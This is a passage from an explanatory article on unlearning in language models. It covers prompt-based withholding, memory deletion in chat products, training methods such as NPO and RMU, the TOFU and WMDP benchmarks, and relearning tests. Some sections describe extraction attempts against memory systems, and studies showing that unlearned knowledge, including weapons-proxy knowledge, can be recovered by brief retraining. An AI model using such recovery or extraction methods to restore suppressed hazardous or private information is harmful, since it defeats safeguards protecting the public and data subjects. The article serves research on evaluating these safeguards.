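On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, a similar instruction did not change the model's answers. A filter that blocked any answer containing a forbidden author's name stopped every answer about the authors in the smallest forget set and 92% in the largest, without blocking anything else.

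Results on WMDP, a benchmark of questions related to dangerous weapons and cyberattacks, were mixed. Telling the model to answer such questions incorrectly lowered its accuracy in biology from 63.7% to 48.7%, while a fine-tuning method called RMU lowered it to 31.2%. In chemistry, the instruction lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 39.0%, and RMU had no effect. Telling a model to answer incorrectly is an odd way to imitate forgetting, though, because the model has to know the right option to reliably choose a wrong one.

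The name filter achieved a perfect result on the smallest forget set, although the model behind it still held every fact about the authors in that set. A benchmark that scores only answers measures what a model discloses, so a method can pass it without making the model forget anything. Thaker and colleagues make this point themselves and call for tests that can tell prompting from fine-tuning. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes prompt methods as changing a model's behaviour but not what it represents.

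MacLeod had to offer people money to find out whether they were withholding words. A tester with a prompted model only has to delete the instruction and ask again. *CAP* (2026) trains a separate program to write prompts that suppress chosen knowledge, and it presents as an advantage that all the knowledge is available again once the developer removes the program.

### Altered examples instead of an instruction

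Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, used a prompt without telling the model to forget anything. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the writer of one review asks the company to remove it. Retraining would be expensive, so the company changes the prompt instead:

1. It begins the prompt with the review to be forgotten, but with the wrong label.
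2. It adds two to six other reviews with their correct labels.
3. It adds the new review that it wants the model to label.

The wrong label makes the model less confident about the forgotten review, and the correctly labelled reviews keep this effect from going too far. The aim is for the model to respond as if it had never trained on the forgotten review.

To test this, Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the model's confidence on forgotten examples with that of models that had never seen them. If the two are indistinguishable, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unseen examples should also flag 1% of forgotten ones. On a set of reading questions, the rate was 2.47% before unlearning ten examples and 1.40% afterwards. Unlearning also lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 60.3%.

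On most measures, the method did better than gradient ascent, a form of training that increases a model's error on the forget set. It left less detectable trace of the forgotten examples in 14 of 16 comparisons. Showing the example to be forgotten with its correct label did not work, and mislabelling a different example was less effective than mislabelling that one.

This is stronger evidence than a refusal, because it compares the model with models trained without the data. But the comparison covers only the model's confidence on those examples. The method also puts the data someone wanted removed into every prompt, where an attacker may be able to extract it. Each deletion makes the prompt longer, and the experiments tested no more than 20. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest using the method as a patch until the company can update or retrain the model.

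*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* argues that making a model give a wrong answer is not forgetting. Its experiments required models to reply "forgot" when the prompt named the answer as something to forget, and to answer other questions normally. A plain instruction never produced the right reply to either kind of question, so the models may have failed to reply in the required form. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B said "forgot" 90% of the time when it should have, but answered only 25% of the other questions correctly. Training the model to respond to a special marker raised its accuracy on the other questions to 80%, and it used "forgot" correctly 85% of the time.

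Researchers now tend to treat these early methods as baselines. *GUARD* (2025), for example, compares its method, which restricts a model's output during generation, with in-context unlearning, plain prompts and output filters.

### When withholding is enough

Thaker and colleagues defend prompts and filters for services where users can send questions to a model but cannot download its weights. If those users are curious but not trying to break the system, hiding a person's details protects that person about as well as removing them would. Prompts and filters can also be a temporary measure while the provider prepares a new version. Thaker and colleagues did not test attempts to trick the model into answering, and their argument does not apply once anyone can download the weights.

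Withholding also suits a model that must decline questions about a particular book, or a game character who must not reveal a secret, because the only requirement is that certain words do not reach the user.

Withholding information is sometimes better than removing it, because some users may still need it. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* describes a company whose assistant helps employees with confidential projects but must not discuss them with outside consultants. If the same model serves both groups, removing the projects from its weights would keep them from the consultants, but the assistant could no longer help employees with them.

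## What happens when a user tells a chat product to forget?

A chat product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini keeps text in several places outside the model. Besides the current conversation, it may hold saved memories (short notes about the user), past chats, summaries of those chats, and logs. This text can affect an answer only after the product puts it in the model's context.

### Where the request goes

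Suppose someone tells a chatbot in March that they have moved to Leeds, and the product saves the memory "User lives in Leeds". In November they open a new chat and type "Forget that I live in Leeds".

In the current conversation, a request to forget only adds another sentence to the context. It may even be the first message in that chat to mention Leeds. If the product has already put the saved memory into the context, the request doesn't remove it. This may explain why, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* (undated, written before 9 September 2026), a change that a user asks for applies only from the next conversation.

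Asking a chat product to forget something can delete a saved memory. ChatGPT users can make this request in the chat or delete the memory themselves in the settings, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (updated October 2026). ChatGPT then stops using that memory to personalise answers. The model has to recognise the request and pick the right memory, so it makes sense to check in the settings that the memory is gone.

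The chat from March still mentions Leeds, and ChatGPT may draw on past chats as well as saved memories. OpenAI therefore advises users to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to remove the information from archived chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The chat where the user asked ChatGPT to forget also mentions Leeds, so a thorough user would delete that too.

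ChatGPT also has a memory summary, which sometimes offers the option "Don't mention this again". Choosing it makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but does not delete the source, much like a not-to-recall cue. The summary can also omit things that ChatGPT still remembers, so a user can't tell from the summary alone whether Leeds is gone. A leftover memory could still cause interference, because ChatGPT may use a remembered location to refine a web search. Someone who has moved from Leeds to York might then get restaurants in Leeds.

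These deletions only edit stored text, so none of them changes the model's weights. Anthropic's undated *How long do you store my data?* says that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of models already trained or training runs in progress. If the company has already used the March chat in training, removing its influence from the model would require unlearning.

### What remains after deletion

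In ChatGPT and the current version of Claude, deleting the March chat does not delete the memory. The table's information on Gemini comes from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated on 26 October 2026.

| Product | How to remove a memory | Effect of deleting the chat it came from |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ask ChatGPT to forget it, or delete it in settings | The saved memory stays |
| Claude | Ask Claude to forget it, or delete it in settings | The memory stays |
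| Claude, older memory system | Ask Claude to edit its summary, or edit it in settings | The summary drops the chat's contents within 24 hours |
| Gemini | Edit or delete it in the memory summary | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers |

Claude's older system, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, rebuilds one summary from the user's chats every day, so deleting a chat removes its contents from the next summary. The newer system saves separate topics during the conversation and keeps them after the chat is deleted. Saving during the conversation makes memory more up to date, but a user who wants to remove Leeds now has to delete both the chat and the saved topic.

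Copies of deleted data can remain on the companies' computers for some time. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Deleted chats disappear from the user's account immediately. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, they are permanently deleted within 30 days unless OpenAI has already separated them from the user's identity or must keep them for security or legal reasons. In 2025, for example, a court order in a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* required OpenAI to keep deleted consumer chats. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025.

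Anthropic also deletes chats from its storage within 30 days, but it may keep them for up to two years if its safety systems have flagged them. It may keep data connected with user feedback for five years. If a user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep a version without identifying details for up to five years.

Google deletes Gemini activity automatically after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, and users can delete it sooner. However, if human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original. Temporary chats stay with the account for 72 hours.

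For most users, the important change is that the product stops mentioning Leeds, which can happen long before the last copy is deleted. Someone hiding from an abusive former partner may care more about getting every copy deleted.

### Taking text out of the prompt

If an application leaves "I live in Leeds" out of the next prompt, the model computes no keys or values for that sentence and cannot attend to it. If the sentence stays in the prompt, an instruction to ignore it can at best make its share of the attention very small. Even when the application leaves the sentence out, the model might still infer where the user lives if another message mentions a ten-minute walk to work at the University of Leeds.

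When a long conversation fills the context, the simplest way for an application to make room is to drop the oldest text, as Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) do for some of the systems in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. The application would then drop the earlier message "I live in Leeds" before the request "forget that I live in Leeds". The request might then be the only remaining record of where the user lives.

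If an application summarises old messages, the summary may still contain an item the user has deleted. Suppose the user mentions living in Leeds in the third message, and after 40 messages the application replaces them with "The user lives in Leeds and is planning a trip to Spain". If the user then deletes the third message from the visible chat, the summary still contains Leeds unless the application rewrites it. If the summary is written after a forget request, the model reads both the fact and the request, and might write "The user asked me to forget that they live in Leeds".

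SimpleMem, one of the memory systems that Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, is designed to compress each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edit them. A forget request can therefore affect only the notes from the stretch that contains it, and an earlier note from March would stay unchanged.

Other systems search stored text for passages related to the user's latest message and add them to the prompt. If a system stores the user's original sentence, a fact extracted from it and a summary, deleting one leaves the other two for a later search to find.

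### Replacing outdated facts

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, includes one of the first tests of what they call selective forgetting. They gave systems a long numbered list of facts in which later statements contradicted earlier ones, and told the systems to trust the newest. Many of the newer statements were false, so that a model couldn't answer from its training. "Single-hop" questions required one fact from the list, while "multi-hop" questions required several, such as where a certain person's spouse died.

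These are results for lists of about 262,000 tokens:

| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, reading the list directly | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, reading the list directly | 60% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reading the list directly | 36% | 5% |
| Keyword search (BM25) with GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 3% |
| MemGPT, a memory system | 28% | 3% |
| Mem0, a memory system | 18% | 2% |

Systems built to manage memory did worse than models that read the list directly. GPT-4o's context held only 128,000 tokens, so it had lost roughly the older half of the list, yet it scored higher than GPT-4.1-mini, which could hold all of it. Losing outdated facts may have helped GPT-4o, but the two models differ in other ways too.

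*Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tests a simple program that uses no language model and keeps only the newest statement about each thing. On the longest list, it got 88% of single-hop and 36% of multi-hop questions right, better than every system in the table. Across all list lengths, it scored 80.25%, compared with 75.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low scores in the table therefore do not necessarily mean that forgetting is hard. A developer who needs only the latest value of a fact can use a fixed rule instead of asking a model to keep track.

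Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that the expected answers to 67 of the 800 questions depended on overwritten facts. One question asks indirectly for the capital of India. The list first gives New Delhi and later Grosseto, a city in Italy, but the expected answer is New Delhi. A system that had deleted the old statement and used the new one would be marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.4% of these questions right, compared with 84.7% of those the simple program solved.

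A model could still answer "New Delhi" from its weights. *CMI-Mem* (2026) notes that this problem may have affected its own results on the test, where a small model and a much larger one tied at 44.2 when managing the memory. The larger model wrote the answers in both cases, and it may have overridden false facts in the memory with true ones from training.

More fundamentally, *Harness the Memory* (2026) points out that a system can do well on this test without removing anything. It only has to prefer the newer fact. Of the three checks, MemoryAgentBench covers interference but not disclosure or recoverability.

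In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), Uddin, Shubham and colleagues tested for interference in more realistic conversations. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates ten people who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter, changing their minds and cancelling plans along the way. The longest histories average almost 2,000 conversations per person, and about a fifth of the changes to what the assistant should remember are deletions. The score for each answer rewards current information and penalises outdated information:

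score = *p* − *λ*(1 − *f*)

Here *p* is the share of required facts that the answer includes, *f* is the share of outdated facts that it avoids, and *λ* is the share of all criteria that concern outdated facts. Suppose an answer should include four current facts and avoid two outdated ones. If it includes three of the current facts and one of the outdated ones, it scores 0.75 − (2/6 × 0.5), or 0.58. The score can't go below zero.

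For six memory systems, the penalty averaged 18.2 points over a week and 29.5 over three months, out of a possible total of 300 across three kinds of task. Their scores before the penalty were also lower over three months, so the penalty removed about an eighth of the score over a week and more than a quarter of it over three months. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system still recommended a historical biography.

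For models that read the conversations directly, the penalty shrank from 32.6 to 17.8 because the longer histories no longer fit in the context. The models lost both outdated and current information, rather than becoming better at forgetting.

### Asking a memory system to forget

Xie and colleagues came closest to testing the Leeds request. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 long simulated dialogues with 135 requests to forget something. Some requests concern a single fact, while others cover a whole category, a period of time or something the user never stated but the system could infer. Each dialogue has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can state that fact in the control version, so it gets no credit for facts it never stored.

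They tested six memory systems, and also gave models the full dialogue without any memory system. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the underlying model, the results were:

| System | Forgot the target when asked directly | Answered questions about other facts | Resisted attempts to extract the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue in the context | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| Search over stored messages | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
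| LangMem | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Mem0 | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| A-MEM | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LightMem | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| SimpleMem | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |

Attempts to extract a fact included role play and yes-or-no guesses, such as "Does the user live in Leeds?" Attempts that failed both after the request and in the control version earned no credit, so a low score in the last column does not mean that all the other attempts succeeded after the request.

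The plain search system failed because it had no way to delete anything. It stored "forget that I live in Leeds" as one more message to search. LangMem, by contrast, deleted facts that nobody had asked it to, including a user's street address.

With the full dialogue in the context, nothing could be deleted, so the model had to follow the request to forget as an instruction. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed it on 53.6% of the direct questions, twice GPT-5.6-Luna's rate. But DeepSeek answered only 46.0% of the questions about other facts, and most of its failures were a blanket "I don't have that information".

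The strictest measure required a system to pass every question about a request, including the extraction attempts, and every question about other facts in the same dialogue. The best system did this for two of the 135 requests. Requiring a pass on every question makes a system look worse than it is, since one with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent questions would pass all ten only 11% of the time. But the separate scores are also low.

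Systems handled requests to replace a fact much better. When users updated a fact, such as a move from Leeds to York, every system running on GPT-5.6-Luna or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But no system scored above 30.5% at protecting the old value from the extraction attempts. A user who only wants correct restaurant suggestions may therefore get better results by stating the new city than by asking the system to forget the old one.

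Xie and colleagues measured how often typed requests to forget fail in some memory systems, but they did not test the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which offer controls for deleting individual memories.

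## How is a model trained to unlearn?

Once a company has trained a model on a chat, the surest way to remove the chat's influence is to train a new model from scratch on the same data without the chat. This retrained model is the reference standard for unlearning. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as a model that behaves as if the forget set, the data to be removed, had never been in its training data.

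A model retrained without certain data may still answer questions about it, but incorrectly. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives the example of an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. A model trained without that author said that the father was a doctor and the mother a military officer. A model that answered "I don't know" would withhold the facts equally well, but it would not behave like the retrained one.

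Developers can seldom afford to retrain a large model. These models learn from trillions of tokens, and a developer would have to process nearly all of them again to remove one person's data, then start over when the next request arrived. Shkabrii and colleagues point out that the largest models are the most expensive to retrain and also memorise the most. Developers therefore look for ways to adjust the existing model's weights, using an amount of computation that depends on the size of the forget set rather than the whole training set.

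### Running training backwards

Suppose the forget set contains a question *x* with the answer *y*. A model with weights *θ* gives that answer the probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*), and its loss, or error, is

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*)

The loss is 0.1 when the probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Ordinary training repeatedly changes the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss. Gradient ascent changes them in the opposite direction, which raises the average loss on the forget set, *L*_F. This makes the right answer less likely without specifying a replacement, so a false answer and a string of repeated words are equally good by this measure.

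Gradient difference also trains the model on the retain set, where the average loss is *L*_R. It minimises

−*L*_F + *L*_R

The second term rewards the model for still answering other questions correctly, which helps keep its language fluent. But *L*_F can grow without limit, so the first term keeps increasing it for as long as training continues.

### A question with two answers

An invented example shows why this does damage. Suppose a model has to say where an author was born, and the only possible answers are Lima, which is correct, and Oslo. Let *z* be the model's score for Lima minus its score for Oslo. The probability of "Lima" is then

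*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*)

The model starts at 90%, so *z* is 2.2. A model that had never been trained on text about the author would give both cities the same probability, so its *z* would be 0.

If we adjust *z* directly, with a step size of 1, each step of gradient ascent lowers it by 1 − *p*. The first step lowers it by only 0.1. After 11 steps *z* is about 0, where it should stop, but it keeps falling. Once the model has almost stopped answering "Lima", each step lowers *z* by nearly 1, even though lowering it further gains nothing.

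Negative preference optimization, or NPO, weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the answers in the forget set as rejected and has no preferred ones. It minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/*β*) log[1 + (*p* / *p*₀)^*β*]

Here *p* is the current probability of the answer, *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and *β* is a positive number that the developer chooses. The effect is to multiply each gradient ascent step by

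*w* = 2*p*^*β* / (*p*^*β* + *p*₀^*β*)

At the start, *p* equals *p*₀, so *w* is 1 and the two methods are identical. With *β* = 1, *w* falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was at the start. If *β* is close to zero, *w* stays near 1 for much longer and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

| Steps | *z* with gradient ascent | *z* with NPO (*β* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
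| 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | −7.7 | −2.4 |
| 100 | −87.7 | −5.2 |
| 1,000 | −987.7 | −7.7 |

NPO takes 1,000 steps to move *z* as far as gradient ascent moves it in 20. The difference matters because a model uses the same weights for many questions. Suppose the model originally gets a question about another author right 95% of the time, and a tenth of every change in *z* carries over to that question. After 100 steps, the model would get it right 0.2% of the time with gradient ascent and 90% of the time with NPO.

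NPO also goes past zero, so it slows the damage without preventing it. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple classifier whose forget examples have little in common. With gradient ascent, the classifier's distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while with NPO it grows with the logarithm of that number. Language models are far more complicated, but in their experiments gradient ascent quickly made a language model produce gibberish, a failure they call "catastrophic collapse".

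Developers usually combine NPO with a retain term. The model then tends to give a fluent but false answer in the same style as the original, much as a retrained model would.

### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the model's internal activations instead of directly lowering the probability of an answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it to remove knowledge that could help someone build weapons. It works in three steps:

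1. The developer picks a layer of the model and draws a random vector *u* of length 1, which stays fixed.
2. On text from the forget set, training pushes the layer's activations towards *c* · *u*, where *c* is a large number.
3. On text from the retain set, training keeps the activations close to those of the original model.

For a token *t*, let *h*(*t*) be the layer's current activations and *h*₀(*t*) the original model's. The method minimises

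average over forget tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖² + *α* × average over retain tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

The double bars with the exponent stand for the squared distance between two vectors, and *α* sets the weight given to the retain set. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

After RMU, text about a forgotten subject produces large, meaningless activations that the later layers can't use. The model nearly guesses on multiple-choice questions, and its open-ended answers may be gibberish. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), forgetting is effective when *c* is larger than the usual length of the activations on the forget set. That length varies by layer, so a value of *c* that works in one layer may be too small in another.

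### TOFU: authors who never existed

Testing whether an unlearned model resembles a retrained one requires a retrained one. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made this practical by using invented data. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the researchers fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since none of these authors appeared in the models' earlier training data, fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the remaining authors produces the retrained model needed for comparison, without repeating the original training.

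For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark compares the probabilities of wrong and right answers:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

The ratio divides the probability that the model assigns to wrong answers by the probability it assigns to the right one, with both adjusted for the length of the answers. If the right answer is "historical fiction", a wrong one might be "romance". A low ratio means that the model still assigns a higher probability to the right answer. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference model. The resulting *p*-value is the model's "forget quality", and a value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the two models.

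A high forget quality is easier to achieve with less data, so it is easier on the 1% task, which has 40 questions, than on the 10% task, which has 400. A model that only refuses to answer can also get a high forget quality, as *K-Bench* (2026) notes.

A second score, "model utility", measures how well the model retains what it should keep. It combines nine results on real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors, so that one very low result drags down the whole score.

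In the original experiments, Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference and two other methods on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. None of the methods made a model forget while keeping it usable. On the 1% task, Llama's forget quality never exceeded 0.01. On the larger tasks, some models scored well on forgetting, but only after their utility had collapsed.

NPO did much better later that year. On the 10% task, Zhang and colleagues found that only NPO with a retain term achieved a forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. With the retain term's weight adjusted, it could forget 90% of the authors. They also found that gradient ascent's forget quality on the 1% task peaked at the sixth step and then fell. A developer could stop training at that point, but the right moment varied unpredictably between tasks, and finding it required the retrained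 model that unlearning is supposed to replace.

### WMDP: a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing dangerous questions would help people who want to build weapons, so the experts asked about related knowledge, such as research methods that someone would need to master before building one. The assumption is that a model that has lost this knowledge will also be less useful for building a weapon.

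The forget sets consist of biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the methods never train on the test questions. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

They measured what the model kept with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10. These are their results for Zephyr-7B, an open model, before unlearning and after each of four methods:

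| Test | Before | RMU | SSD | SCRUB | LLMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 50.2% | 43.8% | 59.5% |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% | 35.0% | 39.3% | 39.5% |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% | 40.7% | 51.2% | 44.7% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 5.48 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so RMU removed most of the measurable knowledge with few apparent side effects. It had a similar effect on the larger Yi-34B, whose biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%.

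WMDP has no reference model retrained without the dangerous documents, and researchers generally treat 25%, the score expected from guessing, as the target. But such a model could probably work out some answers from ordinary biology, so it might score well above 25%. A method that lowers the score to chance may be removing more than it should.

### Where the methods stand

TOFU, WMDP and MUSE remain central to the field. MUSE tests whether models can forget news articles and the *Harry Potter* books. Newer comparisons penalise a model for forgetting too much as well as too little. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. Its forgetting score is higher when less knowledge remains, and its privacy score is higher when checks for traces of the forgotten data give the same result as on a retrained model.

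| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The retrained model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because a model can get part of an answer right without having been trained on it. Gradient difference scores 0.97, which is too high, because a model that does unusually badly on one person's details reveals that someone tried to remove them. SimNPO, a version of NPO that adjusts for answer length and does not use the original model as a reference, came closest to the retrained model.

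NPO's low rank is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using only the forgetting and utility scores, because a developer without a retrained model could not calculate the privacy score. This probably favoured settings that forget too much. They also report that combining the scores differently gives a very different ranking.

Shkabrii and colleagues developed PINT, which trains a model so that its activations on the forget set contain as little information as possible about the next token. They compared PINT with six older methods across eight tests. Instead of using one setting per method, they tried about 2,400 settings in total and compared the best trade-offs between forgetting and utility that each method could reach. A score of 1 means reaching the target without any loss of utility. PINT averaged 0.95, and none of the older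 methods exceeded 0.90.

PINT also worked on a much larger model, Llama-3-70B. It lowered the model's score on the WMDP computer security questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, and its MMLU score by only 0.2 points. Other groups have made smaller advances. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two models, and *EvoMU* (2026) reports nearly complete forgetting on TOFU's 5% task with little loss elsewhere.

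News articles are still difficult to unlearn. In the MUSE test, every method that Shkabrii and colleagues tried reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as a model retrained without them.

### Lost knowledge and odd answers

Knowledge close to the forget set usually degrades most. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make a model forget 5% of the invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors worsened less, and its knowledge of general facts hardly changed.

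An average score can hide this kind of loss. RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by only one point, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. If its scores in those two subjects fell by 25 points each and its scores in the other 55 did not change, the average over subjects would fall by 0.9 points.

Shkabrii and colleagues tested this more directly by teaching a model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then making it forget the occupations of 256 of them. RMU reduced accuracy on those occupations to near chance, but it also reduced accuracy on the same people's university subjects from 99% to 19%. PINT kept accuracy on the subjects at 97%. RMU pushes everything in the forget set towards the same point, which makes it hard to forget one fact about a person and keep another.

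Unlearned models can also give strange answers. When Maini and colleagues asked one about an invented author's future plans, its reply trailed off into "running running running". Zhang and colleagues found that a model taught to say "I don't know" may start saying it in response to common-sense questions.

Fluent false answers look better and match what a retrained model does. In examples from *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026), the unlearned model fluently gives the wrong name. This is harmless when the people are invented, but a real person who asked a company to remove their details might prefer a refusal to a convincing false biography.

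The direction in which RMU pushes the activations can also affect unrelated behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness, and the models still unlearned but did better on a test of truthful answers. A badly chosen direction could presumably make a model worse in a way that nobody thought to test.

### Choosing the forget set

TOFU supplies an exact list of what to forget, but a developer handling a real request first has to find the relevant material among trillions of tokens or write a substitute. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) argues that current methods depend heavily on good forget sets, which take a lot of work to build, and proposes having a language model write them in the style of a textbook.

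A larger forget set is not necessarily better. *Confess What You Know* (2026) tried to reconstruct TOFU's facts without access to the original training data. One approach produced 4,000 question-answer pairs, compared with 400 in the real forget set, but recovered only 15.8% of the true facts.

The exact contents of the forget set sometimes matter little. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that a random 5% of the WMDP biology set worked about as well as the full set if training made more passes through the smaller set. Even 1% was enough after more than 70 passes. They attribute much of the effect to keywords. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) varied the share of factually correct items in a forget set from 0% to 100%, and the results of gradient ascent barely changed.

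These findings suggest that the methods often suppress a subject rather than the particular statements in the forget set. That may be what a developer wants for dangerous biology, where nobody can list every fact in advance. It is less suitable for a privacy request, where the developer must remove one person's address without removing anything about their neighbours.

Choosing the retain set poses a related problem. Li and colleagues collected ordinary biology and computing texts to protect those subjects, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles. This was because texts too close to the forget set could teach the model the same material again. However, the Wikipedia articles gave the model little indication of which parts of virology it should keep.

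## Does unlearning remove material from the weights?

After RMU, Zephyr-7B did little better than guessing on the WMDP biology questions. Its answers alone can't show whether it lost the knowledge or only stopped using it, so researchers change the model slightly and test whether it can answer more of the questions.

The simplest relearning test measures how quickly a model relearns the forgotten facts. Deeb and Roger point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) that the result is hard to interpret. If a model answers correctly after 50 steps of retraining, it may have recovered facts that were still in its weights, or the retraining may have taught them again. Deeb and Roger designed a version of the test that rules out the second possibility.

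### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Suppose a developer has made a model forget the years of 785 historical events. The test has three steps:

1. The tester randomly splits the events into five groups of 157.
2. The tester briefly retrains the model on the years of the events in four of the groups.
3. The tester asks for the years in the fifth group, which the retraining never mentioned.

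The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. If the model now gets the fifth group right, it can't have learned those years from the retraining, so they must still have been in the weights. Unlearning had only made the model less likely to give such answers, and retraining on some of them reversed this for the rest. In people, too, a few reminders brought back interference from a forgotten list.

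Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, and a model trained there. If unlearning removes the date, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which world a model came from. With *Y* for the correct answer, *θ* for the trained weights and *U*(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

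Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Nobody can calculate it for billions of weights, so accuracy on the held-out facts serves as a stand-in.

In the experiments, Deeb and Roger used three methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The facts came from a list of 20th-century events, from MMLU and from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They did the unlearning with plain text but used multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test. They kept only models whose accuracy on other questions had fallen by no more than 5%, and then calculated

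recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts after retraining / original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% for every method. Even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after retraining.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge the model recovered, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the unlearned model would still have recovered 28 of the original model's 35 points above chance, or 80%.

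The results differed for facts learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people, then trained it to unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, little better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than its original training does, so the changes are easier to reverse. If so, results on TOFU may be too optimistic, because models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning.

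After retraining on the other birthdays, a control model that had never seen any of them before answered at most 31.2% of the held-out ones correctly, so the retraining itself taught the model almost nothing about the held-out birthdays.

A model can pass this test without having lost anything if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, because exposing some facts would not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a model that hid facts this way. They stored birthdays in the first half of the layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some of them while still giving others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised it to 83% on the rest. The test therefore detected the hidden birthdays in this case, but it can't be used for a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with others.

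### Rounding the weights

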